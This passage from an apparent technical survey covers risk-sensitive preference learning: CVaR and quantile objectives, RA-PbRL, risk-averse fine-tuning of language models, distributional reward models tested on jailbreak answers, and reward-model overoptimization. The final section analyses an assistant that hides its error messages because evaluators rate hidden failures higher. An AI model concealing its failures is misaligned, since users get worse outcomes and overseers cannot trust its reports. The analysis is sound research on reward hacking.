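In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead train a policy against several of its earlier versions at once, so that it doesn't adapt too closely to the latest one. They tested this on a model with 9 billion parameters.

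| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

More stable training is a better explanation for the improvement than the method's ability to handle non-transitive preferences, which Wu and colleagues partly credit. The training signal for this version came from one reward model, which gives each response a single score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle.

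### Whether cycles explain the gains

Other results also suggest that cyclic preferences don't explain the general model's gains. Zhang and colleagues trained language models using SPPO and a variant of it, with preferences from either their general preference model or a Bradley-Terry model. Training with the general model produced higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons, but lower win rates in 10 of the 12 after the benchmark's correction for length. The policies trained with it had learned to write longer answers, by up to 65%.

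Huang and colleagues' hybrid did better after the correction. They train a policy on it in three rounds and change the weights of its two parts each round. In round t, the score has a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part a weight of 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and a weight of 0.42 in the third, against 1.58 for the score. With the smaller preference model, this schedule had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2, against 43.0% when both parts had a weight of 1 throughout. On Arena-Hard it reached 46.8%, against 40.9% for SPPO with a Bradley-Terry model. The best results therefore came from a method that relied mostly on the score.

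Koriyama and Liang's theory explains why the two approaches often produce similar policies. They study a version of the game in which a response's payoff is its log-odds of winning instead of its probability of winning. If scores can reproduce those log-odds exactly, the opponent's choice doesn't affect which response is best, and the equilibrium is the policy RLHF would find. If scores can nearly reproduce them, the difference between the two policies is roughly proportional to the error. Since most apparent cycles in one person's choices seem to come from variation over time, this error may be small for a single evaluator. It could be larger for a group whose members want different things.

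Where preferences form cycles, the solution involves randomising. Like proportional shares, this suits matters of taste better than medical advice. A chatbot that recommends a different treatment each time someone describes the same symptoms would be hard to trust, even if no fixed recommendation could win a majority against every other.

The comparisons above do not test whether cycles explain the pair preference model's advantage. A direct test would collect many human choices on every pair within small groups of responses, then fit a reward model and a pair preference model of equal size. If cycles matter, the pair preference model's advantage should be concentrated in the groups where people's choices form a cycle.

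## Risk-sensitive objectives learned from comparisons

A policy can have a high average return, or beat every other policy most of the time, and still occasionally fail badly. Developers who want to prevent such failures can train for a risk-sensitive objective, which depends on the lowest returns as well as the average.

Suppose policy A always returns 5, while policy B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The usual objective is expected return, the average over all episodes, which is 5 for A and 7 for B. The τ-quantile is the lowest return x such that the policy returns x or less with probability at least τ. B's 0.5-quantile, or median, is 10, but its 0.1-quantile is −20. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return among the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.1, B's CVaR is −20 because it includes only the episodes that return −20, while A's is 5.

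For other values of α, the worst fraction may include only some of the episodes with a given return. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use a formula that covers this case:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − X, 0)] }

Here X is the return, b is a target, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of the target. At α = 0.8, the best target for B is 10. B falls short by 30 in a tenth of episodes, or by 3 on average, so its CVaR is 10 − 3/0.8 = 6.25. At α = 1, CVaR equals expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. A has the higher CVaR whenever α is below 0.6.

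### Which objectives need the size of a preference

Now suppose that B's failures return −100 instead of −20.

| Objective | A | B, failures at −20 | B, failures at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 5 | 6.25 | −3.75 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | −20 | −100 |
| 0.1-quantile | 5 | −20 | −100 |
| Median | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The three outcomes are in the same order in both cases, so an evaluator who never errs would give the same answers. Every quantile comparison between A and B also stays the same, but expected return and CVaR at α = 0.8 now favour A instead of B.

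To train for expected return or CVaR, developers therefore need to know how strong evaluators' preferences are, which they can infer from choices only through a preference model. With a rationality parameter of 0.1, evaluators prefer a return of 5 to one of −20 92% of the time, and to one of −100 99.997% of the time, a difference developers could detect. But if evaluators also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they prefer 5 to −60 in 94.9% of comparisons and 5 to −100 in 95.0%. Telling these rates apart would take hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Comparing −60 with −100 directly is much more informative, because evaluators would choose −60 93% of the time, but would split evenly if the two were equally bad.

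Multiplying all returns by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the policies in the same order under all three objectives. Errors in particular scores can affect the ranking, and CVaR magnifies errors in the scores of the worst outcomes. If a reward model scores B's failures at −10 instead of −20, B's expected return rises by 1, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 rises by 10. If evaluators exaggerate losses, CVaR adds more risk aversion to the caution already in their comparisons.

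Quantiles avoid these problems. Gilbert and Weng proposed them in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016), partly because people often give grades such as "good" or "bad" instead of numbers. Their method needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes. For each outcome, it finds the policy that is least likely to end there or worse. The best achievable τ-quantile is the lowest outcome for which this minimum probability is at least τ. A developer could therefore use any preference model that ranks trajectories correctly, even if its preference probabilities are wrong.

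A quantile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. At τ = 0.11, B's quantile is 10, so B beats A even if B's failures return minus a million. Maximising the win rate, as Nash learning does, has the same weakness when evaluators make no mistakes, because B has the better return 90% of the time and so wins however bad its failures are.

### Risk over an episode or at every step

Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested risk, also called iterated risk, applies it at every step to the value of what could happen next.

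Suppose an episode has two steps, each of which independently pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. The return is 0 in a quarter of episodes, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter. The worst half contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so static CVaR is 0.5. Nested CVaR starts from the last step, where the worst half pays 0, so the value of that step is 0. The same calculation for the first step gives a total of 0. With ten such steps, static CVaR would be about 3.8, but nested CVaR would still be 0.

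Nested risk is easier to compute because standard dynamic programming can work backwards one step at a time. If each reward belongs to a single step, the best action depends only on the current state. But nested values are hard to interpret. If one draw at the start decided the whole return, with the same probabilities of 0, 1 and 2, nested CVaR would be 0.5 instead of 0. An evaluator who judged only returns would see no difference between the two cases.

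Static CVaR is easy to explain as the average return in the worst episodes, but an agent's best action may depend on the rewards it has already received. Suppose a robot first receives 0 or 20 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, and α is 0.6. All the episodes that start with 0 are among the worst 60%, so the robot should maximise its average return in them by gambling. Only the worst of the episodes that start with 20 count, so there it should take the sure 4. This plan has a static CVaR of 8.2, compared with 7.5 for always gambling and 7.3 for never gambling. Nested CVaR favours never gambling.

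However, the robot doesn't need to remember everything. Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that if the return is a sum of step rewards, the best policy under static CVaR and related objectives needs only the current state and the running total of rewards. Wang and colleagues' method plans this way. It picks a target b, subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, and finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall. It repeats this for different targets and keeps the best policy.

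### RA-PbRL

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, adapted both kinds of risk to evaluators who compare whole trajectories. The difficulty is that such comparisons reveal only total scores, which developers can divide among steps in many ways. Suppose chance sends a robot down a good route worth 1 or a bad route worth 0, with equal probability. These two reward functions give the same totals:

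| | Good route, steps 1 and 2 | Bad route, steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Second reward function | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

No comparison of whole trajectories could tell the two reward functions apart. But if a developer calculated CVaR separately for each step at α = 0.5 and added the results, the first would give 0 and the second −1. Such a measure is therefore undefined when only the totals are known. If the score depends on the whole history, there may be no step rewards at all.

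Zhao and colleagues therefore require that a risk measure depend only on total scores. Static CVaR already does. For nested CVaR, they attach the whole score to the end of the trajectory and work backwards through every possible history. In the two-step example, the four possible histories end with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2. With α = 0.5, the value after a first reward of 0 is 0 (the worse of 0 and 1), and the value after a first reward of 1 is 1 (the worse of 1 and 2). The value at the start is the worse of these two, which is again 0. Zhao and colleagues prove that this method always agrees with the usual nested calculation if the score is a sum of step rewards.

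Their theory covers weighted averages of quantiles,

Φ(X) = ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dG(τ)

where F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of the return and G determines how much weight each quantile receives. CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the quantiles from 0 to α. The guarantees require an upper limit on how concentrated the weight is, which for CVaR is 1/α. A single quantile has all the weight at one point, so the guarantees do not cover the one objective that needs only an order.

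Zhao and colleagues also assume that the task has finitely many states and actions. They take a trajectory's score to be a weighted sum of the numbers in a known embedding, where each number is either zero or at least a certain distance from zero. They also assume that choices follow a known formula, such as the Bradley-Terry model, and that the developer already has a method that finds the best policy for any fully specified task.

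The algorithm repeats four steps in each episode:

1. It counts how often each action has led to each next state, and keeps every set of transition probabilities that is close enough to these counts.
2. It fits a score to the recorded choices and keeps every score that makes similar predictions.
3. It drops any policy that does worse than some other policy under every remaining combination of score and transition probabilities.
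4. From the remaining policies, it picks the two whose risk-adjusted values could differ most, runs each once, and asks an evaluator which trajectory is better.

RA-PbRL is based on PbOP, an earlier algorithm for maximising expected return, and also resembles the procedure in *Dueling RL*. The main change is that RA-PbRL uses static or nested risk to calculate policy values.

As in the analysis of *Dueling RL*, regret here means the total amount by which the algorithm's policies fall short of the best one. For static CVaR, Zhao and colleagues prove that after K episodes it is at most roughly

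(1/α) · (S²A·H^(3/2) + d) · √K

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and d the length of the embedding. The average shortfall per episode therefore approaches zero, but more slowly for smaller α. By this bound, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 requires 25 times as many episodes to reach the same average.

The nested bound also depends on the rarest state a policy can reach. If a policy reaches that state with probability p, the part of the bound that comes from unknown transitions is proportional to 1/√p. A similar factor applies to embedding coordinates that are rarely nonzero. Zhao and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid these factors in every task.

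For example, suppose a robot has a 20% chance of an error at each of five steps, and its choice of action matters only after five errors in a row, which happens once in 3,125 episodes. With α = 0.1, nested CVaR averages over only the worst tenth of what could happen next, which at every step is another error. The policy's value therefore depends entirely on what the robot does in a state it almost never reaches. Under static CVaR, episodes with five straight errors make up only 0.3% of the worst tenth.

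### Tests of RA-PbRL

Zhao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a task with four states, three actions and six steps, at values of α from 0.05 to 0.4. They ran each setting 50 times and compared RA-PbRL with PbOP and with ICVaR-RLHF, which learns a nested CVaR objective from comparisons. RA-PbRL had significantly lower regret than either. Its regret grew linearly at first and then more slowly, as the theory predicts. Results varied more between runs when α was small.

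The second test used Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. It compared RA-PbRL with PbOP and TRC, a CVaR-based method for safe reinforcement learning, but not with ICVaR-RLHF. Training used 10 million steps and 10,000 preference labels. RA-PbRL again did better than both baselines.

These results are weak evidence that the method would work in practice. No people took part, and in Half-Cheetah the labels came from the robot's total reward. PbOP ignores risk, so it unsurprisingly did worse on a measure of risk. ICVaR-RLHF compares each trajectory with a random reference that never improves. Zhao and colleagues' definition of regret counts both trajectories in each comparison, so this baseline's regret must keep growing however well its policy learns.

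Half-Cheetah is also an odd test of caution, because in its standard version chance affects only the robot's starting position and speed. Its states are continuous, so the researchers replaced the algorithm's exact calculations with linear functions trained by gradient descent. The proofs don't cover that version. Like *Dueling RL*, the exact algorithm would be hard to scale up, since even the small task has 248,832 possible histories before the last action.

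### Smoothed quantiles

Quantiles are difficult to learn even when the program observes rewards directly, because a small change in probability can make them jump. B's 0.11-quantile is 10, but it would fall to −20 if the probability of failure rose from 10% to 11%. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, proved a limit on regret that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, avoid this growth by averaging the quantiles just below the target:

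smoothed τ-quantile = (1/w) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from τ − w to τ

where w is the width of the interval. Suppose τ is 0.15 and w is 0.1. Half of the interval from 0.05 to 0.15 covers B's failures, so the smoothed quantile is the average of −20 and 10, which is −5. The exact quantile is 10.

With smoothing, the sizes of preferences matter again. A's smoothed quantile is 5, so A beats B. If B's failures returned 1 instead of −20, the order of outcomes would be the same, but B's smoothed quantile would be 5.5 and B would win. When w is 0.05 or less, the interval excludes the failures, and only the order matters.

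The algorithm narrows the interval during training by setting w = τ/log(e + t) in episode t, counting from 0. At first w equals τ, so the objective starts as CVaR at α = τ and gradually becomes the exact quantile. In the example, w falls to 0.05 after 18 episodes. But if B failed 14% of the time, w would have to fall to 0.01, which would take about 3.3 million episodes. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that some such difficulty is unavoidable, since in some tasks every algorithm has regret inversely proportional to this required width.

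Computing quantiles exactly is also hard, so *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses approximate solutions. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that even calculating the quantile of a fixed policy, in a task with two states and one action, belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method.

They tested an approximate version on selling an asset. The seller sees up to ten random offers between 0 and 24 and must accept or reject each one immediately. In the policies they show, the seller accepts a first offer of 14 or more when τ = 0.1, 22 or more when τ = 0.5, and only 24 when τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.5, the median, the total shortfall over 2,000 episodes was 1.15, against 9.13 for UCBVI, a standard method that maximises expected return. At τ = 0.9 it was 0.79 against 2.79. At τ = 0.1, the only cautious setting, the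 shortfall was measured in expected return, which UCBVI is designed to maximise, and UCBVI did better (15.73 against 229). The experiment shows that the method can learn a chosen quantile, but it gives little evidence that the method prevents bad outcomes.

### What comparisons add to the cost

Learning a cautious policy takes more data even when the program observes rewards, because fewer episodes fall in the tail. Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for CVaR, which are proportional to 1/α. Wang and colleagues showed that when returns lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can in general guarantee regret below about √(SAK/α). At this rate, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 means ten times as many episodes are needed for the same average regret per episode. Their algorithm achieves this rate if returns vary continuously, an assumption that *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order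 Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes for the leading term.

The clearest result on the extra cost of comparisons is in Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. In their setting, an evaluator compares one trajectory per episode with a fixed reference, and the score is a sum of step rewards with d unknown weights. If the program knows how actions change the state and all labels follow the preference model, regret for static CVaR is at most roughly

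(d/κ) · √(K/α)

where κ is the lowest slope of the preference model's curve, which also appears in the bound for *Dueling RL*. If the program saw exact scores instead, about d suitably varied trajectories would reveal all the weights, and regret would stop growing. In this setting, growth with √K is therefore entirely a cost of comparisons. Caution multiplies that cost by √(1/α), or about 3.2 at α = 0.1.

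The factor 1/κ is largest when some trajectories are much worse than the reference. It is about 150 when the largest score difference is 5, and about 22,000 when the difference is 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for tasks with catastrophic failures, where developers have most reason to use CVaR. Zhao and colleagues' static bound doesn't include this factor, but their proof bounds the error in predicted choices and then treats that as a bound on the error in scores, even though converting one into the other requires dividing by κ.

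Wrong labels also do more harm. If an adversary reverses up to C labels, Ni and Lai's regret bound gains a term of dC/(κα), so each reversed label can add ten times as much regret at α = 0.1 as it would for expected return. Ni and Lai's algorithm, like that of Shi and colleagues, gives less weight to comparisons where its estimate is uncertain. In simulations of four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently lowered regret compared with the same algorithm without it.

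If the program also has to learn how actions change the state, the bound gains a term proportional to (H/α) · S√(AK). This term doesn't contain κ, because the program observes the states directly. As α shrinks, it grows faster than the term for learning the score, so for a very cautious objective, learning the environment may contribute more to the bound than learning the score from evaluators.

Training the policy on a learned reward requires more computation. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) point out that the usual method for optimizing CVaR learns only from the worst fraction α of each batch. With α = 0.05, it discards 950 of every 1,000 trajectories, including all the successful ones. The reward model can score new trajectories without further comparisons, so the discarded ones need not waste evaluators' time. Luo and Delage add a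 second term to the objective, the average of the quantiles from 0 to α. This average equals CVaR, so the goal stays the same, but the algorithm can learn the quantiles from every trajectory. In their tests, this made learning substantially more efficient.

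## Risk-averse training of language models

A chatbot that rarely fails may always mishandle a few prompts, or it may occasionally give a bad answer to any prompt. Suppose a harmful answer scores −10 and every other answer scores 0. Model A always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and never to the rest. Model B gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, whatever the prompt. Both average −0.1, but whether they have the same CVaR, the average score over the worst cases, depends on whether developers count each answer or each prompt's average score as a case.

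| Average over the worst 1% of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to all prompts | −10 | −10 |
| Answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | −0.1 | −10 |
| Prompts, ranked by their average answer | −10 | −0.1 |

Risk also arises when evaluators disagree about an answer, when an answer beats most rival answers but loses badly to a few, and when the reward model is wrong. Each method below addresses only some of these risks.

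| Method | Source of risk | Taken as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse fine-tuning | Prompts and sampled answers together | The reward model |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | Sampled answers to each prompt | The reward model |
| Distributional preference learning | Disagreement between evaluators or their instructions | The evaluators' labels |
| Risk-sensitive preference games | Rival answers, in the main version | The pair preference model |
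| Ensembles and pessimistic estimates | Reward model errors from limited data | Judgements that evaluators share |

### Training on the worst answers in a batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes one step of standard RLHF. The language model still answers a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model still scores the answers, but training uses only the lowest-scoring answers. The KL penalty stays in place.

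A model trained only on failures from the start might never learn what a good answer looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, train on the whole batch for the first 30 rounds, and then steadily shrink the batch to its worst answers. In their film review task, it shrinks from 128 answers to the worst 52, or 40%.

The tasks were to continue a film review so that it sounded positive, and to continue Wikipedia comments or other web text without toxicity. The reward models were existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity. The table shows average scores on the hardest prompts (those that already scored worst) and, where the paper reports them for both methods, on all prompts.

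| Task and model | Hard prompts: RLHF | Hard prompts: risk-averse | All prompts: RLHF | All prompts: risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

The improvement on all prompts is odd, because standard RLHF maximises the average score minus the KL penalty, and a risk-averse policy should not beat it on that objective if training has finished. The risk-averse policy can still score higher on average by moving further from the original model, and there are signs that it did. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a fixed set of ordinary texts, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Training on the worst 20% instead of the worst 40% raised both the average score and the perplexity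 again. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same KL divergence. The averages over all prompts also come from single runs.

The hard-prompt scores measure how well the model responds to unpleasant openings, so they provide little evidence about rare bad answers to ordinary prompts. The same classifier also supplied the training reward and scored the results. One prompt was the start of a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scored this well above standard RLHF's continuation, although the resulting review makes little sense.

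### One model for several risk levels

A developer may want more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the risk level α as an input, so developers can adjust the risk level after training. The training objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the possible answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts and a range of α values.

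A second network learns a threshold for each prompt and risk level. If fewer than a fraction α of the sampled answers score below the threshold, training raises it, and if more do, training lowers it. It therefore settles near the α-quantile and serves as the target in the CVaR formula. The language model then receives

adjusted score = threshold − (1/α) · max(threshold − score, 0)

where the score already includes the KL penalty. With α = 0.2 and a threshold of 3, answers that score 3 and 9 both count as 3, but an answer that scores 1 counts as 3 − 5 × 2 = −7. The model gains nothing from making good answers better, and a lot from avoiding bad ones.

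Liu and colleagues tried three ways of giving the model its risk level. Writing the level into the prompt worked worse than using it to adjust the final layer or the attention layers, which combine information from different words. Adjusting the attention layers added only about 1% to the number of parameters.

The model was trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested at the levels in between. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model on avoiding harmful answers. Each figure is the average of the worst fraction α of scores, and higher is safer.

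| Training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk level in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The single model almost matches the separate ones, as intended, but so does a model trained only at α = 0.1, at every level. On this task, developers could therefore always use the most cautious setting. An adjustable level is useful only if caution makes the model worse in some other way, and the score here measures only harm, so it would not show a loss of helpfulness. On film reviews, the most cautious model did score lower at α = 0.8 (0.79 against 0.90), but the standard deviations were at least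 0.2.

Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model judge the safety of the answers, which makes their evidence stronger than Chaudhary and colleagues'. On the harm task, this judge preferred the separately trained models 52–56% of the time, but the best of the five fixed-level models only 42–47% of the time. Most of the advantage over simpler alternatives therefore remained when the scorer changed, though the researchers say human evaluation is still needed.

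### Predicting a spread of scores

Both methods need a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. If some evaluators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, a standard reward model merges their choices into one score, roughly the Borda count, and a helpful but dangerous answer can come out well. Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, instead predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, answer A's score has a normal distribution with mean μ(A) and standard deviation s(A), and the preference model is

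P(A ≻ B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model. An answer gets a wide spread if it often loses to weak rivals and often beats strong ones, because no single score could explain both. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. A refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but informative answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The model predicts that evaluators choose the harmful answer 69% of the time. But the 0.01-quantile is −0.2 for the refusal and −2.7 for the harmful answer. A developer who ranks answers by this quantile would choose the refusal.

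Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They did not give the reward model labels showing which was which. They then gave it pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and helpfulness accuracy is how often it scored the answer humans chose higher on ordinary prompts.

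| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

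Compared with the standard model trained on the same data, the best version roughly halved the jailbreak rate and lost two percentage points of helpfulness accuracy. The improvement came from ranking answers by the quantile, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they ranked answers by the mean. The method also detected that the data mixed two criteria. In the normal version, the text of an answer explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed data, against 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data.

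In these tests, a reward model chose between two prepared answers. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the low quantile, and such training could lead a chatbot to harmful answers for which the reward model predicts a narrow spread of scores.

A low quantile can also mislead when people want different things. In the college chatbot example, 80% of students lose 1 from reading about Pell Grants and 20% gain 20. If we set the value of omitting the information to 0 for everyone, including it has a low quantile of −1, so a cautious chatbot omits it. If we instead set the value of including it to 0 for everyone, omitting it is worth 1 to most students and −20 to the rest, so the cautious chatbot includes it. The students' choices are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from comparisons which quantile is right.

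### Caution about the rival answer

Nash learning does without scores and rates an answer by its average win rate against the answers of a competing policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace this average with a risk measure. Suppose answer A beats every rival 60% of the time, while answer B beats nine rivals out of ten 70% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time. B has the higher average, 64%, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10%. The paper also uses entropic risk,

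−(1/c) · log( average of e^(−c × win rate) )

which gives more weight to low win rates as c grows. At c = 10 it is 60% for A and 33% for B.

Horwitz and colleagues also account for risk from prompts, evaluators and sampled pairs of answers. Risk aversion about prompts changes which prompts training concentrates on but not the best policy for each prompt, while risk aversion about evaluators or rival answers changes the best policy itself.

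Ordinary Nash learning can train a single policy against itself because the two players' win rates add up to 1. Risk measures don't seem to preserve this property. If an answer is equally likely to win or lose, each player's CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, so the two values add up to 0 instead of 1. Training two large language models instead would roughly double the compute required.

The solution depends on a property of CVaR and entropic risk: adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure. Suppose the second player's payoff is minus the first player's win rate. For any answer y, that payoff equals y's own win rate minus 1, so the second player's risk-adjusted values are the first player's values minus 1. Subtracting the same number from every answer's value doesn't change the policy, so both players face the same problem, and their shared solution is

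π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(v(y)/τ)

where v(y) is the risk-adjusted win rate of y against π itself, and τ is again the weight of the KL penalty. The argument requires both players to use the same risk measure. The proof that training converges quickly also requires the KL penalty to be strong enough to outweigh the distortion that the risk measure introduces.

### The claim of robustness without lost performance

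Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both preference and harm. A language model judged which answer was better, and a separate cost model judged which was safer. An answer won only if it was judged both better and safer. The opponents were the starting model, sampled at five levels of randomness, and three other small models.

The table shows how much each kind of risk-averse training changed the average win rate on the worst quarter of prompts, in percentage points, compared with the best risk-neutral baseline. The last two rows of results use different values of α.

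| Training | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Severe harm | Low-severity harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, c = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Entropic, c = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Entropic, c = 5, with a look-ahead step | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Only one of the five versions of risk-averse training improved on the baseline for every kind of prompt, although the paper describes the method as better in every case. The tests used 100 samples, so the worst quarter is small. On the worst eighth of random prompts, the best version won 37.1% of the time and the baseline 27.1%, with reported variation of about 10 points for each.

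The claim that risk-averse training does not reduce average performance rests on comparisons between the trained models on random prompts. The best risk-averse models scored one to three points higher on safety than a risk-neutral model, and the judge did not prefer their answers significantly less often. This is encouraging, though tests of this size could miss a small drop.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the gains to the risk measure. First, training guarded against unlucky draws of rival answers, while the tests measured performance on unlucky prompts. Second, the risk-neutral baselines in the table are labelled k = 1, which seems to mean that they compared each answer with one rival at a time. A risk measure needs several rivals, and using more of them would make training steadier even without risk aversion.

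The objective is also limited as a guard against disasters because a win rate cannot fall below zero. An answer certain to lose because it is dull therefore counts the same as one certain to lose because it is dangerous.

### When the reward model is wrong

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the damage from reward model errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model played the part of the human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true improvement was close to

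d(a − b·d) for picking the best of n answers, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best of n helps most at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers. By d = 4, the whole improvement has gone. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. The KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, but did not give a better true score at the same distance.

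Answer quality declines because a search for high scores also finds answers that the reward model overrates. One remedy is pessimism, which lowers a score where the estimate is uncertain. Developers can measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random starting points. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and a strange one 6, 2 and 0.5. The strange answer has the higher average, but ranking answers by their lowest score puts the ordinary one first.

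Thomas Coste and colleagues tested such rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in a setting like that of Gao and colleagues but with a quarter of the labels wrong. Pessimistic ensembles almost eliminated the decline when picking the best of n responses. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and with a small KL penalty they prevented it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), however, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members had been pretrained separately.

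More recent work focuses on guarantees. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that picking the best of n answers eventually gives worse results as n grows, and they give a pessimistic selection method that avoids this. Horwitz and colleagues (2026) prove that pessimism is unnecessary when the set of answers is finite and there are enough comparisons between them. The policy computed from plain estimates then approaches the right one, with an error inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Convergence is slower for risk-averse objectives. For CVaR, the error bound grows with 1/α², so α = 0.25 needs 16 times as many comparisons as a risk-neutral objective. The result is of limited use for language models, which can write far more answers than anyone could compare.

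### Why caution does not correct a wrong score

All these guarantees concern errors that more data would fix. If evaluators share a mistake, every reward model in an ensemble learns it, so taking the lowest of five estimates does not remove it. Caution can even make matters worse, as with the assistant that can hide its error messages. Suppose again that half of all installations fail. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one (−4 against −3), but evaluators rate it higher (−1).

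| Policy | Apparent average | Apparent CVaR, α = 0.5 | True CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its errors | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Hides its errors | 2 | −1 | −4 |

Standard training favours hiding errors by 1 point, and risk-averse training favours it by 2. The gap is larger because risk-averse training concentrates on the outcomes that look worst, and hiding a failure makes those outcomes look better.

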